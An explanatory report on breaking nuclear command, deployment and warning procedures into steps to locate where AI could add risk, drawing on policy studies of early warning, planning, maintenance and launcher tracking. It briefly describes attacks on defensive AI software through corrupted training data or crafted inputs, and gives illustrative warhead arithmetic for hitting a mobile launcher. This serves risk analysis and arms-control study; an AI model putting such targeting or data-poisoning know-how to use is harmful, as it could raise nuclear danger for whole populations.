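# Breaking nuclear forces and crisis decisions into steps to find where AI adds risk

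## What does it mean to break nuclear risk into steps, and why do it for AI?

Step-by-step analysis of nuclear risk examines how a state could come to use nuclear weapons through error or bad judgement. Analysts divide the running of a nuclear force into separate acts, from guarding a warhead in storage to sending a launch order. They then work out how each act could go wrong and what would stop the error from affecting later acts. Analysts now apply this approach to artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces are adopting AI for some of these acts and promising to keep it out of others.

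In this kind of analysis, a step is one act in which a person or machine takes in information or an order and passes on a result. There are three steps in this example: a satellite detects heat and sends a signal, an officer reads the signal and reports a launch, and the president hears the report and decides to wait.

### Weapons, warning and command

The United States has three types of nuclear delivery system, together called the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in silos on land, submarines carry ballistic missiles at sea, and bombers carry cruise missiles and gravity bombs. Each type puts different pressure on the state that owns it. An enemy knows where the silos are and could target them in a first strike, which creates a temptation to fire their missiles early. Submarines are hard to find, which gives a state second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate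 after absorbing a nuclear attack. Bombers are slow, but their crews can turn back.

Firing before the enemy's warheads arrive goes by two names. Launch on warning means doing so on evidence that may come from only one family of sensors; launch under attack means waiting until two independent families agree. (Many writers use the first phrase for both.)

Either policy depends on early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and analysts that detect and assess a possible missile attack. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how American infrared satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff and ground radars from Alaska to Greenland then track the missile. An ICBM reaches the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Decision time is the part of that flight between a credible indication of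 attack and the last moment a launch order can still take effect. A false alarm is an indication of attack when no attack is under way.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the American system, including flying command posts, undersea cables and telephone lines. The system grew piecemeal over decades and has to meet two competing requirements. A presidential launch order must always get through, even on a damaged network, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one.

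Other nuclear states' command systems differ from the American one. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a simpler Chinese system with no Cold War hardware to refit, and Indian and Pakistani systems that keep command hubs close to the political centre, which raises worries about single points of failure. A list of steps for the American system will therefore not fit the Chinese or Pakistani one. Most of the public detail is about the United States, with less on Russia, and step lists for other countries require a good deal of inference.

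### Four kinds of launch

In a deliberate launch, a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons while broadly right about the facts. An accidental launch results from a technical fault or mishap. In an unauthorised launch, someone with no right to order a launch causes one. In an inadvertent launch, a leader deliberately gives the order, mistakenly believing that the country is under attack.

Inadvertent launch differs from the others because it can happen even when every lock, code and crew works as intended. The error occurs earlier, in the evidence or in how someone interprets it. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, also treats weapon accidents separately from early-warning events, because an accidental detonation, though serious, would probably not lead to nuclear escalation in most cases.

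Reports classify nuclear use differently. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides it into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues for the US State Department, groups accidental with unauthorised use and puts everything that leaders choose into a second category. The study's term "inadvertent escalation" is broader than inadvertent launch and covers any underinformed decision to use nuclear weapons, such as one by a leader who wrongly thinks that an enemy in a conventional war is attacking his nuclear command system.

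The two-way split is useful for AI because accidental and unauthorised use depend on how well machines, and people working with machines, perform, while leaders' decisions depend on what information reaches them and how they handle it. An AI system can therefore contribute to a catastrophe by influencing leaders' decisions, even if it has no control over weapons.

### What a command system does

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) briefly defines each. Shanahan is a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The steps in the table are illustrative.

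| Function | What it covers | An example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | A technician clears a missile part for further service |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | A planner chooses a cruise missile's flight path |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | An operator labels a satellite alert |
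| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | A president picks an option, or none |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons | A crew checks that an order is genuine |

A function is still much larger than a step. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides missile warning, which is one part of situation monitoring, into four stages. Surveillance collects and processes sensor data. Correlation combines the data with intelligence. Warning tests whether the information is valid, partly by voice contact with the sensor sites, and assessment judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. Each stage contains several steps. The neat order of the functions also comes partly from the diagram. Cortino and Murphy expect the five functions to blur together in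 a crisis, as leaders and operators rush to reconcile conflicting inputs.

### Deployment steps and decision steps

Deployment steps are what people and machines do to weapons and forces before and during a crisis, such as guarding a storage site, replacing a part, sending a submarine to sea, or raising a bomber's readiness. Decision steps are the conclusions they reach and the orders they give, such as concluding that a signal is a missile or that an attack is real, or ordering forces to fire or hold. Force management consists mostly of deployment steps, while situation monitoring and decision-making consist of decision steps. Planning and force direction contain some of each.

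Steps in handling nuclear forces fail differently from steps in a crisis decision. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a storage site where an AI system controls entry by recognising faces or other bodily features. A malfunction could let the wrong people near the weapons or shut out a crew with a valid order. Both are physical failures at a known place, and a guard may have time to notice. A faulty decision step produces a false statement, which can move through the command system as fast as a correct one.

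The steps also affect each other across borders, because one state uses another's deployments as evidence. In another of McDonnell and colleagues' examples, an AI system that looks for changes in an adversary's nuclear force movements gives too much weight to a routine fluctuation. A second system uses that output to compile strategic warning for leaders, so the warning contains a reason for alarm even though the adversary has done nothing unusual.

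### The kinds of AI that matter

"Artificial intelligence" covers very different kinds of software, some of it old. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can in principle trace a bad result to the rule that produced it. In the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE used such methods to combine radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct interceptors towards them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early-warning systems still rely on rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation.

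During training, a machine learning program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in example data. It then applies them to new inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies two consequences. People generally cannot translate the parameters into comprehensible rules, so they cannot see why the program produced a particular output. They also need some ground truth to test an output against before they can recognise it as bad. There is very little ground truth for nuclear war. McDonnell and colleagues point out that crises and wars are rare and mostly unlike one another, so most of the available training data reflects peacetime competition, when the same action can mean something quite different.

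Large language models are machine-learning systems that learn from text and produce text. They matter in nuclear affairs because they could be used as analysts and advisers. In September 2025, Shanahan judged them too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. That judgment will become dated as the models improve, but his other concern will stay relevant for longer. Staff may use a model for a non-nuclear purpose, and its output may end up in an assessment that shapes nuclear plans without being labelled as the model's.

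An AI agent takes actions to pursue a goal, often across several computer systems, without a person instructing it each time. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what advanced agents do will be far harder than giving them a task. Agents also complicate step-by-step analysis, because an agent may combine several steps and remove the handover where a person could have checked the intermediate result.

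These differences affect what counts as an AI-specific risk, which is a failure that occurs because an AI system performs the step and that a person or ordinary software would not produce in the same form. For example, if a cable is severed and a trained model misinterprets the resulting silence with high confidence, the model's error may well be AI-specific, but the severed cable is not.

### The procedure

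Published versions of the method differ in their detail, but their parts fit together into one procedure:

1. Choose a state and a scenario, and list the steps in order.
2. For each step, record who or what performs it, what information or order comes in, and how much time there is.
3. Write down how the step can fail. It may give a wrong result, a late one or none, or a correct one that the next person misreads.
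4. For each failure, name the later step that could catch it.
5. Mark where AI could enter, and which kind. Then revise the entries on failure and on catching as if the AI were already in place.

Listing the steps is hard because nuclear command has no clear boundary. By Shanahan's account, the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed into them. Saltini and colleagues note that most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives a case that a narrow list would miss, in which a state lets an AI system order non-nuclear attacks on enemy satellites. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may see a strategic threat, even though no AI is involved in either side's nuclear command.

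Identifying a step that could catch a failure also requires care, because a later check adds little if it uses the same information as the step before it. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data of a real attack. The same article argues that an AI system combining only sensor data would therefore almost certainly have reported one. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could have recognized the false alarm.

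Labeling a hot spot detected by an infrared satellite is an everyday step that shows how the procedure works. The hot spot could be a missile, a space launch or a fire on the ground. Software applies its rules to label it, and an operator checks the result. The inputs are the brightness, position and movement of the heat source, plus whatever the operator knows about the place. Time is short because a missile's entire flight takes less than thirty minutes. The step can fail by calling a fire a missile, calling a missile a fire, or giving no answer.

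Radar provides the main check later. The US Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that use different physical principles, and a fire on the ground produces no missile track on radar. Radar should therefore expose the false alarm before it gets far into the conference calls where officers weigh a warning. Radar would also detect a missile that the first step had missed, but some of the decision time would be gone.

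If a trained model replaces the rules, it may well be better at telling fires from missiles, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives in warning systems. But the model may also confidently label a heat pattern unlike anything in its training data, and an operator who can't see why may accept the label. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. McDonnell and colleagues describe a related failure, in which headquarters loses contact with several sensors through a technical fault and an AI system flags the loss as a likely attack.

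Radar remains a good check on all this as long as its data reach the commander by a separate path. If the same model also performs sensor fusion, combining satellite and radar data into one assessment, a single fault could corrupt both, and the analyst has to remove radar from the list of checks. The procedure is meant to find cases like this, where a choice about one step changes the entry for a later one.

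McDonnell and colleagues have produced the closest thing to a large-scale version of this breakdown. They built a matrix of eight nuclear functions, from targeting to battle damage assessment, against types of AI, and graded how far the United States, Russia and China had gone with each application, from "exploring" to "implemented" or "rejected". They then presented a projection of the three countries' nuclear forces around 2035 to two workshops of AI and nuclear specialists. Their matrix is good at showing where AI could enter, but much less specific about which later step would stop an error. A RAND report starts instead from an unwanted event, an inadvertent nuclear conflict, and uses simple fault trees, which are diagrams that trace the event back to the failures that could combine to cause it.

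### Why "AI in nuclear weapons" is too coarse a question

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes that officers in nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with software that completes their words. Nobody objects to that use of AI, and nobody seriously proposes letting a computer decide to launch. The disputes are about the uses in between, such as predicting when a part will fail, planning a missile's route, merging sensor data or suggesting options to a commander. An argument for or against one of these uses is little help in judging the others.

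Broad terms also make sources seem to disagree more than they do. Mishra and Reiner write that AI has been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan, in the same month, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Much of this disagreement disappears once rule-based warning software has its own name. But Mishra and Reiner also quote 2025 testimony in which General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, spoke of adopting machine learning "into the nuclear systems architecture", which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its command networks also suggests such integration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the plan as having three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with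 AI central to "make sense", and bringing in NC3 as one of its lines of effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* likewise describes AI as arriving first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, meaning software that summarises a situation or proposes options to the human who decides.

No one has found a sound way to add up the effects and judge whether AI would raise or lower nuclear risk on balance, either. McDonnell and colleagues tried and concluded that they could not, because too much depends on the details of how AI is used. They took a warning from an older research programme that tried to sort military technologies into offensive and defensive ones. That programme failed on cases like barbed wire, which helps a defender but also helps an attacker hold captured ground.

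The usual reassurance, that a human stays in the loop, is too coarse in the same way. The phrase means that a person must approve an action before it happens, and the United States applies it to all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that it is still unclear whether such commitments cover the assessment of early-warning data. An article in War on the Rocks adds that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not a human stays in the loop. For example, a fully automated chain could start with raw sensor data and end with a high-confidence recommendation to a leader. This would still count as having a human in the loop because the leader makes the decision, but the leader would have only the machine's output to base it on.

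## Which steps in keeping and deploying nuclear forces could AI take over, and which are the riskiest?

A missile that a crew can fire within minutes has already been through nearly all of its deployment steps. Technicians have tested it and fitted the warhead, and planners have given it targets. A warhead in a storage bunker still has most of those steps ahead of it. Each remaining step takes time and gives someone a chance to discover that the reason for taking it was mistaken, so how a state keeps its weapons affects how much damage one error can do. It also limits where AI could be used, since AI can only take over steps that a force has.

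### Four ways of keeping a nuclear weapon

A silo missile on alert needs only an order to launch, and changing its target takes seconds. McDonnell and colleagues cite a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich on Russian command systems, which describes launch equipment that stores several flight plans. Headquarters sends the number of a plan, and the equipment selects the missile's path in 10 to 15 seconds. Ordinary rule-based software can do this. Leaders who expect to lose their silos in an attack have to decide early enough for crews to carry out the order, which takes 5 to 15 minutes, before the warheads land.

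Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that judging AI in a command system requires looking at the forces the system controls, and he uses silos as an example. A state that gave up its silo missiles would face less danger from a false warning, because it would no longer have missiles it might need to launch early. The same warning software is therefore more dangerous in a state that depends on silos than in one that depends on submarines.

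Submarine crews finish most of their steps before a crisis begins. The missiles and warheads are aboard when the boat leaves port, and on patrol the crew's main tasks are to stay hidden and listen for messages. Leaders who trust the submarines to survive can wait to see whether a reported attack is real. Communication is the hard step, because most radio signals do not travel far through seawater and a submarine that puts up an antenna is easier to detect.

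Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that carry a missile and can fire it from many places. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that China and North Korea rely on them so that a retaliatory force can survive an attack, while Russia has them alongside silos and submarines. An enemy may well know where the launchers are garrisoned, so in a crisis the crews drive them out and hide. This step doesn't apply to missiles in silos, and a commander can reverse it by ordering the launchers back to garrison.

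Some states store their warheads apart from their missiles. Outside analysts have generally inferred that India and Pakistan do this in peacetime, and that China did it with most of its force for decades. Before a launch, crews have to fetch the warhead, move it under guard and fit it to the missile. If the missile is on a mobile launcher, crews in a crisis also have to move the launcher.

| Step | Silo missile on alert | Submarine on patrol | Mobile launcher | Warhead stored apart |
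|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the warhead | Already complete | Complete before sailing | Often complete in advance | Still to do |
| Move to a hiding or firing place | No such step | Complete before the crisis | Still to do if in garrison | Still to do if the missile is mobile |
| Stay hidden | No such step | For the whole patrol | After leaving garrison | Depends on the missile |
| Check the order and fire | Possible within minutes | Possible soon after the order gets through | Possible soon after reaching a firing place | Possible only after assembly |

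Suppose a false alarm shows missiles due in half an hour. A leader whose warheads are stored in bunkers probably can't launch in that time, even if he believes the alarm. He can order crews to start fitting the warheads, and the delay gives him time to see that no explosions follow and cancel the order. A leader with silo missiles on alert would have to decide within minutes.

But the delay also creates risks. A storage bunker is a fixed target, so a real attack could destroy the warheads before anyone fits them. Warheads are easier to steal or damage on the road than in storage. An opponent who sees convoys leaving the bunkers may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. States will accept the extra steps only while they think enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack, and AI could strengthen or weaken that belief.

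### Maintenance, guarding, planning and communications

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part will fail, so technicians can replace it shortly beforehand. On a silo missile, a wrong estimate wastes a part or takes one missile off alert. On a submarine, the crew may discover the mistake mid-patrol, far from a depot. Inspections and tests can catch many of these errors. McDonnell and colleagues would also use AI in the supply chain to spot a wrongly calibrated fuse or a component from a restricted supplier. Finding such a defect could prevent an accident as well as a breakdown.

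A trained model that misjudges how a part ages will misjudge it in every missile of that type. A fixed replacement schedule can also be wrong across a whole fleet, but engineers can read the schedule and see why it is wrong. With a trained model, they may learn of the fault only when many missiles fail tests at around the same time.

Hruby and Miller imagine storage sites where software monitors cameras and fence sensors, robots and drones patrol, and even guns respond to intruders in place of human guards. These uses matter most where warheads are stored apart from missiles, because guards then have to protect the storage sites, the missiles and the transport between them.

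AI could also help monitor staff. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, looking for signs such as money problems, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that software could flag cases for a human reviewer. The reviewer can dismiss a false flag but won't see a case the software misses, so human review is much better at protecting employees who are wrongly flagged than at keeping unreliable people away from the weapons.

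Planners could use AI before a conflict to choose flight paths and match weapons to targets. In an example from McDonnell and colleagues, a planner tells the software to maximise the chance of destroying one target and adds no other conditions. The resulting plan works for that target but throws up a cloud of dust and fallout that spoils the missions against nearby targets. Another planner has time to catch this in peacetime, but staff who have to rewrite plans quickly during a war may review them only briefly.

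Planning software can also add to the danger when it works well. McDonnell and colleagues expect that better modelling of explosions would let planners destroy a target with less fallout, by using a smaller weapon or a higher burst. That might make a leader more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. This would not show up as a failure in any later check, because the software would have done exactly what its users wanted.

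Hruby and Miller think AI could help communications by detecting cyberattacks and finding new routes for messages when part of the network is down. Submarines and dispersed launchers would benefit most, because a launch order has to reach them over long and fragile links. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that if an enemy disabled a group of satellites, software could look for military, commercial or allied systems to replace them. Leaders who can still reach their forces have less reason to fire before they lose contact. Hruby and Miller add that American and Russian doctrine allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, so a network that recovered quickly might remove a reason to escalate.

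An attacker could target the defending software itself by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to make it misread an intrusion as normal traffic. Hruby and Miller recommend that armed forces learn from using the software in less dangerous military networks before they put it into nuclear ones. Borrowed commercial links also complicate step-by-step analysis, because the systems that carry a nuclear order could change from minute to minute.

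### Delivery vehicles that steer themselves

Hruby and Miller call a delivery system fully autonomous if it can do things like change course, avoid interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human involvement. A ballistic missile does not qualify because people choose its target and course before launch, even though nobody controls it afterward. By this definition, no state had a fully autonomous nuclear weapon in 2021.

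Russia had come closest, at least in its announcements. In March 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could supposedly stay in the air for days. Hruby and Miller judged that Poseidon was probably only semi-autonomous. Its explosion would be so large that it hardly needs to search for a precise target, and its operators could give it a place to detonate. They found no public detail about how Burevestnik would steer itself.

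The US Air Force has said it planned its B-21 bomber so that it might fly some missions without a crew, but only non-nuclear ones. China has said nothing about autonomy in nuclear weapons, so outsiders guess at its intentions from its work on cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders and drones.

An autonomous nuclear-armed vehicle might travel for hours or days out of contact, while its software chooses a route and perhaps a target, and no person could catch an error during that time. A bomber's slow journey is a safeguard because its crew can turn back when a leader corrects a mistaken order. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but it flies for half an hour or less on a fixed course. An enemy could also interfere with an autonomous vehicle on its way. Hruby and Miller note that false satellite-navigation signals can change a drone's flight path.

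There is still a serious case for such weapons. A state whose vehicles can slip past missile defences is more confident that it can retaliate, so it has less reason to launch on warning. More precise targeting might also reduce the number and size of the weapons a state thinks it needs. Hruby and Miller weigh these benefits against the vehicles' unpredictability, which could lead opponents to assume the worst, and recommend a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

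Two other analysts, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, had proposed a narrower rule covering only weapons that nobody could recall or redirect. Hruby and Miller preferred the broader ban for the time being, partly because they expected it to be easier to verify. Lin gives a reason to doubt that it would be easier. Inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a state could easily disguise the purpose of that code. A satellite photograph of an underwater vehicle won't show whether the vehicle can choose its own target.

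In 2021, Hruby and Miller also objected that algorithms still had trouble identifying objects, reacting in real time and navigating without satellite signals. Anyone using those judgements now would have to test them again, because they describe the technology of that year. The objection about recall doesn't depend on them, since a vehicle that navigated perfectly would still carry out a mistaken order.

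### How an opponent's AI could find submarines and launchers

Submarines and mobile launchers protect a state's ability to retaliate only if they stay hidden, and an adversary can use AI to look for them. Image recognition can pick out vehicles in satellite photographs far faster than analysts can. Other software can learn the launchers' routines, such as where they usually go, to narrow the search. Sensor fusion can combine weak clues from several sources into one likely position.

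Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a mobile launcher could be anywhere in 10,000 square kilometres and that one warhead destroys vehicles across 50 square kilometres. An attacker who knows nothing more needs 200 warheads to be sure of hitting it. If a satellite sees the launcher once, just as the attacker fires, the attacker needs far fewer. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher can get 20 kilometres away in any direction during a 30-minute missile flight, so the attacker has to cover a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, which takes 25 warheads. If the attacker can use sensors to follow the launcher throughout the flight and redirect the missile, one warhead may be enough.

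With tracking that good, an attacker may not need nuclear warheads. McDonnell and colleagues point out that conventional missiles with better target recognition could destroy targets that once required a nuclear barrage. A state might then start to lose its nuclear forces during a conventional war, and its leaders might use the rest while they still could.

Submarines are harder to find. Software can help separate a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of the sea and combine reports from many sensors, but Hruby and Miller saw many technical obstacles in 2021. In 2025, Lin still wrote that the danger would arise if an adversary could combine AI with advanced sensors to locate submarines. Hruby and Miller think the worry is greatest for countries whose submarines must pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean.

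McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could also help a state to move and conceal its weapons, place decoys and interfere with an enemy's collection of signals. Hruby and Miller raise the possibility that camouflage could fool a recognition program more easily than it fools a human analyst. It isn't clear whether AI would help more with hiding weapons or with finding them, so a government with submarines or launchers to protect can't assume that it will help more with hiding.

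Hruby and Miller, citing the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, say that AI-enabled tracking can be destabilising even if other states only believe that it works. A government that fears for its launchers might send them out earlier in a crisis, keep warheads fitted in peacetime, build more missiles or plan to launch on warning. Hruby and Miller expect the pressure to be strongest on states with small arsenals. All of these responses except building more missiles remove time in which a false alarm could be discovered. One state's use of AI can therefore lead another to remove steps from its own nuclear procedures, even if the second state has no AI in its nuclear forces.

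Hruby and Miller accept that being able to see launch preparations could be stabilising for the country doing the watching, which gets earlier notice of a real attack. But it also puts pressure on the country being watched to act early. Using AI to watch for launch preparations seems the most worrying of the AI uses that touch deployment steps, because it can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions.

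### How analysts have ranked the uses

*Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers uses of AI that come well before any launch decision. It sets out four priority areas for assessment but does not rank them.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared views in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Her employer, the European Leadership Network, commissioned reviews of the literature from each country except the United States, which already had the largest public literature. It then held two workshops, the second with experts from all five countries, but did not poll governments.

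| Source | Basis for sorting | More favourable | Uncertain, or needing care | To avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hruby and Miller | Benefit, risk and effect on stability | Reliable communications; physical security; planning | Early warning; decision support, though the summary calls it relatively low risk | Automated retaliation; fully autonomous delivery |
| McDonnell and colleagues | Whether a use would lower nuclear risk; no ranking | Weapon safety and security; survival of forces; longer decision time; de-escalation | Operations and maintenance; performance of nuclear and non-nuclear forces; planning and decision support; missile defence | No single use |
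| CSIS | Distance from a launch decision; no ranking | No grades | Security and defence; intelligence and warning; modelling and data analysis; logistics and maintenance | AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Saltini | Type of AI model | States see value in situational awareness, early detection and decision support | Models without the highest risks, under human control | High-risk models, with large language models posing exceptional risks |

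Automated retaliation, in which machines would fire back without a new decision by a leader, is at the bottom of the table's only true ranking. The sources agree much less about the uses in the middle.

No single risk grade fits decision support, because the label covers everything from a map display to a program that recommends a nuclear strike. In the summary of their paper, Hruby and Miller rate both decision support and communications as relatively low risk and probably stabilising. In their final comparison, they give only communications that rating, and they want states to look closely at the risks of decision support. McDonnell and colleagues list decision support under uncertain effects, but they also count software that generates options for leaders among the ways to reduce risk, because it could save time or favour de-escalation.

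Hruby and Miller's comparison has the same problem with early warning. It puts missile detection and prelaunch detection in one category. Yet their text describes AI in existing warning systems as probably stabilising, if states manage the risks, and the detection of mobile missiles before launch as destabilising. A reader who looked only at the overall grade would miss that prelaunch detection threatens second-strike capability.

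The age of the studies matters too. Hruby and Miller published in August 2021. McDonnell and colleagues did their research between October 2021 and February 2022, and described the AI systems of the time as narrow and brittle. By November 2023, Saltini was writing about language models that could handle many different tasks, and she objected that they produced confident falsehoods, were open to cyberattack and worked in ways that nobody could follow. The leading models are no longer narrow, and how often they produce falsehoods should be measured again. Saltini's sorting by type of model still explains part of the disagreement. She recommended a moratorium on high-risk models in nuclear command, whereas Hruby and Miller welcomed decision support, because they had different software in mind.

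### Lin's six criteria

Lin offers a checklist for judging a proposed use. In his view, AI in a nuclear setting is less risky if one or more of these conditions hold:

1. The stakes are fairly low and mistakes do little harm.
2. Companies are pursuing the same application or a similar one, so the armed forces can learn from their experience.
3. People have enough time to review the output.
4. People can check the output against a clear ground truth.
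5. The AI function is separable, so that users and the rest of the system can carry on if it fails.
6. Some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin does not turn the conditions into a score because they have no common unit. The more of them a use meets, the more sense it is likely to make. This lets readers compare uses, but a use can meet a condition and still be a terrible idea. For example, Lin says an AI system that launches ICBMs would be less dangerous if people could disable a missile after an accidental launch, but he does not suggest that anyone should build such a system.

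Software that predicts when a guidance part in a silo missile will fail does well on all six conditions, as Lin expects of predictive maintenance. A single mistake wastes a part or reduces the missile's time on alert. Airlines use similar tools. Technicians have days to consider the software's advice, and they can return to fixed inspections if it breaks down. Tests of the missile would limit the damage from a bad prediction. However, ground truth is a little weaker than it looks, because when technicians replace a part early, they never learn when it would have failed. Mistakes could also do more harm if one model covers every missile, for the reason given above.

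Software that searches satellite photographs for an opponent's mobile launchers in peacetime also passes most of the list. A false sighting mostly wastes an analyst's time, and an error doesn't fire a weapon. Image recognition is a large commercial field. Analysts have time to check each result and can still search by eye without the software. They can confirm many sightings with other images, although they can't easily count the launchers that the software missed. In a war, they would have less time for review and the stakes would be higher.

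Using AI to help destroy an opponent's nuclear forces first could push that opponent towards launching on warning. Lin's criteria mainly cover what happens when AI fails, but this danger arises when AI succeeds. He offers the criteria for risks that a state creates through its own deployments, and treats an adversary's AI-enabled ability to destroy forces first as a separate problem. A state can't solve that problem by being careful with its own software, and Lin doubts that treaties will solve it because they are hard to verify.

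The distinction also explains why Lin and McDonnell and colleagues disagree about maintenance. Lin is assessing mistakes by the software, and calls maintenance a safer testing ground because errors there might cause only minor inconvenience. McDonnell and colleagues put it among the uncertain uses because of its effect on military power. Good maintenance keeps more weapons available, and a more capable force could affect leaders' decisions about escalation. Lin's view seems more useful for most maintenance uses, since a few extra missiles on alert would change little between countries with large arsenals. The effect on military power deserves more attention when arsenals are small.

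### What outsiders know about adoption in 2026

In June 2025, Lin wrote that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Outsiders can confirm mostly older, rule-based automation. McDonnell and colleagues found that the United States had automated the transmission of its emergency launch messages, and they were almost certain that China had automated parts of the control of its land-based missiles.

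Hruby and Miller's matrix of adoption, finished in 2022, is the most detailed public account, but many of its entries are inferences from non-nuclear programmes. It uses the probability terms of American intelligence agencies, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" means at least 95. For example, Hruby and Miller judge that the United States is "almost certainly" pursuing machine learning to recognise mobile launchers, reasoning that this would extend Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone video. They also mention an unclassified news report that the United States was developing such a system, which is suggestive but does not show that anyone has put it into service.

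Evidence about submarines is even weaker. McDonnell and colleagues thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning to process underwater sound, but said they did not know whether the US Navy still had the mission of hunting enemy missile submarines. They also found Chinese naval research on combining data from underwater sensors and uncrewed vehicles. The entry for Russia relies partly on a company's claim that its aircraft software could detect submarines automatically.

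AI adoption is easier to see at steps that nuclear forces share with other organisations. Lin cites a 2023 report that the US Air Force had chosen an AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as its official system. The Air Force maintains America's silo missiles and nuclear bombers, but the choice alone does not establish that the program covers them. Lin also cites a 2019 report that AI was helping to evaluate 1.1 million holders of security clearances. Some of those people may well work with nuclear weapons, but that is an inference.

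Official intentions for AI are clearer than official practice. General Cotton testified in 2025 that the American command wanted to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture, but he did not say which steps had changed. CSIS warns that the effects of AI in conventional forces on the nuclear mission may be "underappreciated". Shanahan has a similar worry about non-nuclear software whose output reaches nuclear plans.

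## How does a missile warning become a launch decision, and where were past false alarms stopped?

Most of what outsiders know in detail about the American warning steps dates from the 1980s. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the steps for a Senate committee investigating the system's false alarms. Marsh (1985), a naval officer, later added timings in a thesis on early warning, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. The sensors and some of the commands have changed. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, still assumed much the same procedure, but it is an inference that the steps run this way in 2026.

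### From a sensor to the president

A warning normally begins with an infrared satellite. Software compares the satellite's signal with the heat patterns of previously detected missiles. A system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also report some that never happened. Radar can detect the missile itself a few minutes later.

The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 three other command posts also received warning data: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. The other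 three posts therefore had two separate sources of information about a submarine missile, the sensors and NORAD.

When a detection might be a threat, the duty officers at the four posts hold a Missile Display Conference. Meanwhile, according to Marsh, one group of NORAD specialists calls the sensor site to ask whether its operators see the same thing. Others check whether the object is already in the catalogue of things in orbit, whether the sun is unusually active, and whether intelligence staff know of a planned test. Officers held these conferences several times a day, mostly for harmless reasons such as a change to a sensor. A conference ends when NORAD's commander decides whether there is a threat.

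If the commander thinks there may be an attack, the next step is a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They try to identify the kind of attack and start to protect their forces, for example by getting bombers ready to take off. The commander also gives a confidence assessment, which according to Marsh is high if both satellites and radar have detected the launch and low if only one has.

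The last step is a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president hears the assessment and decides what to do. Nobody had convened one when Marsh wrote, and Barrett and colleagues knew of no American case as of 2013.

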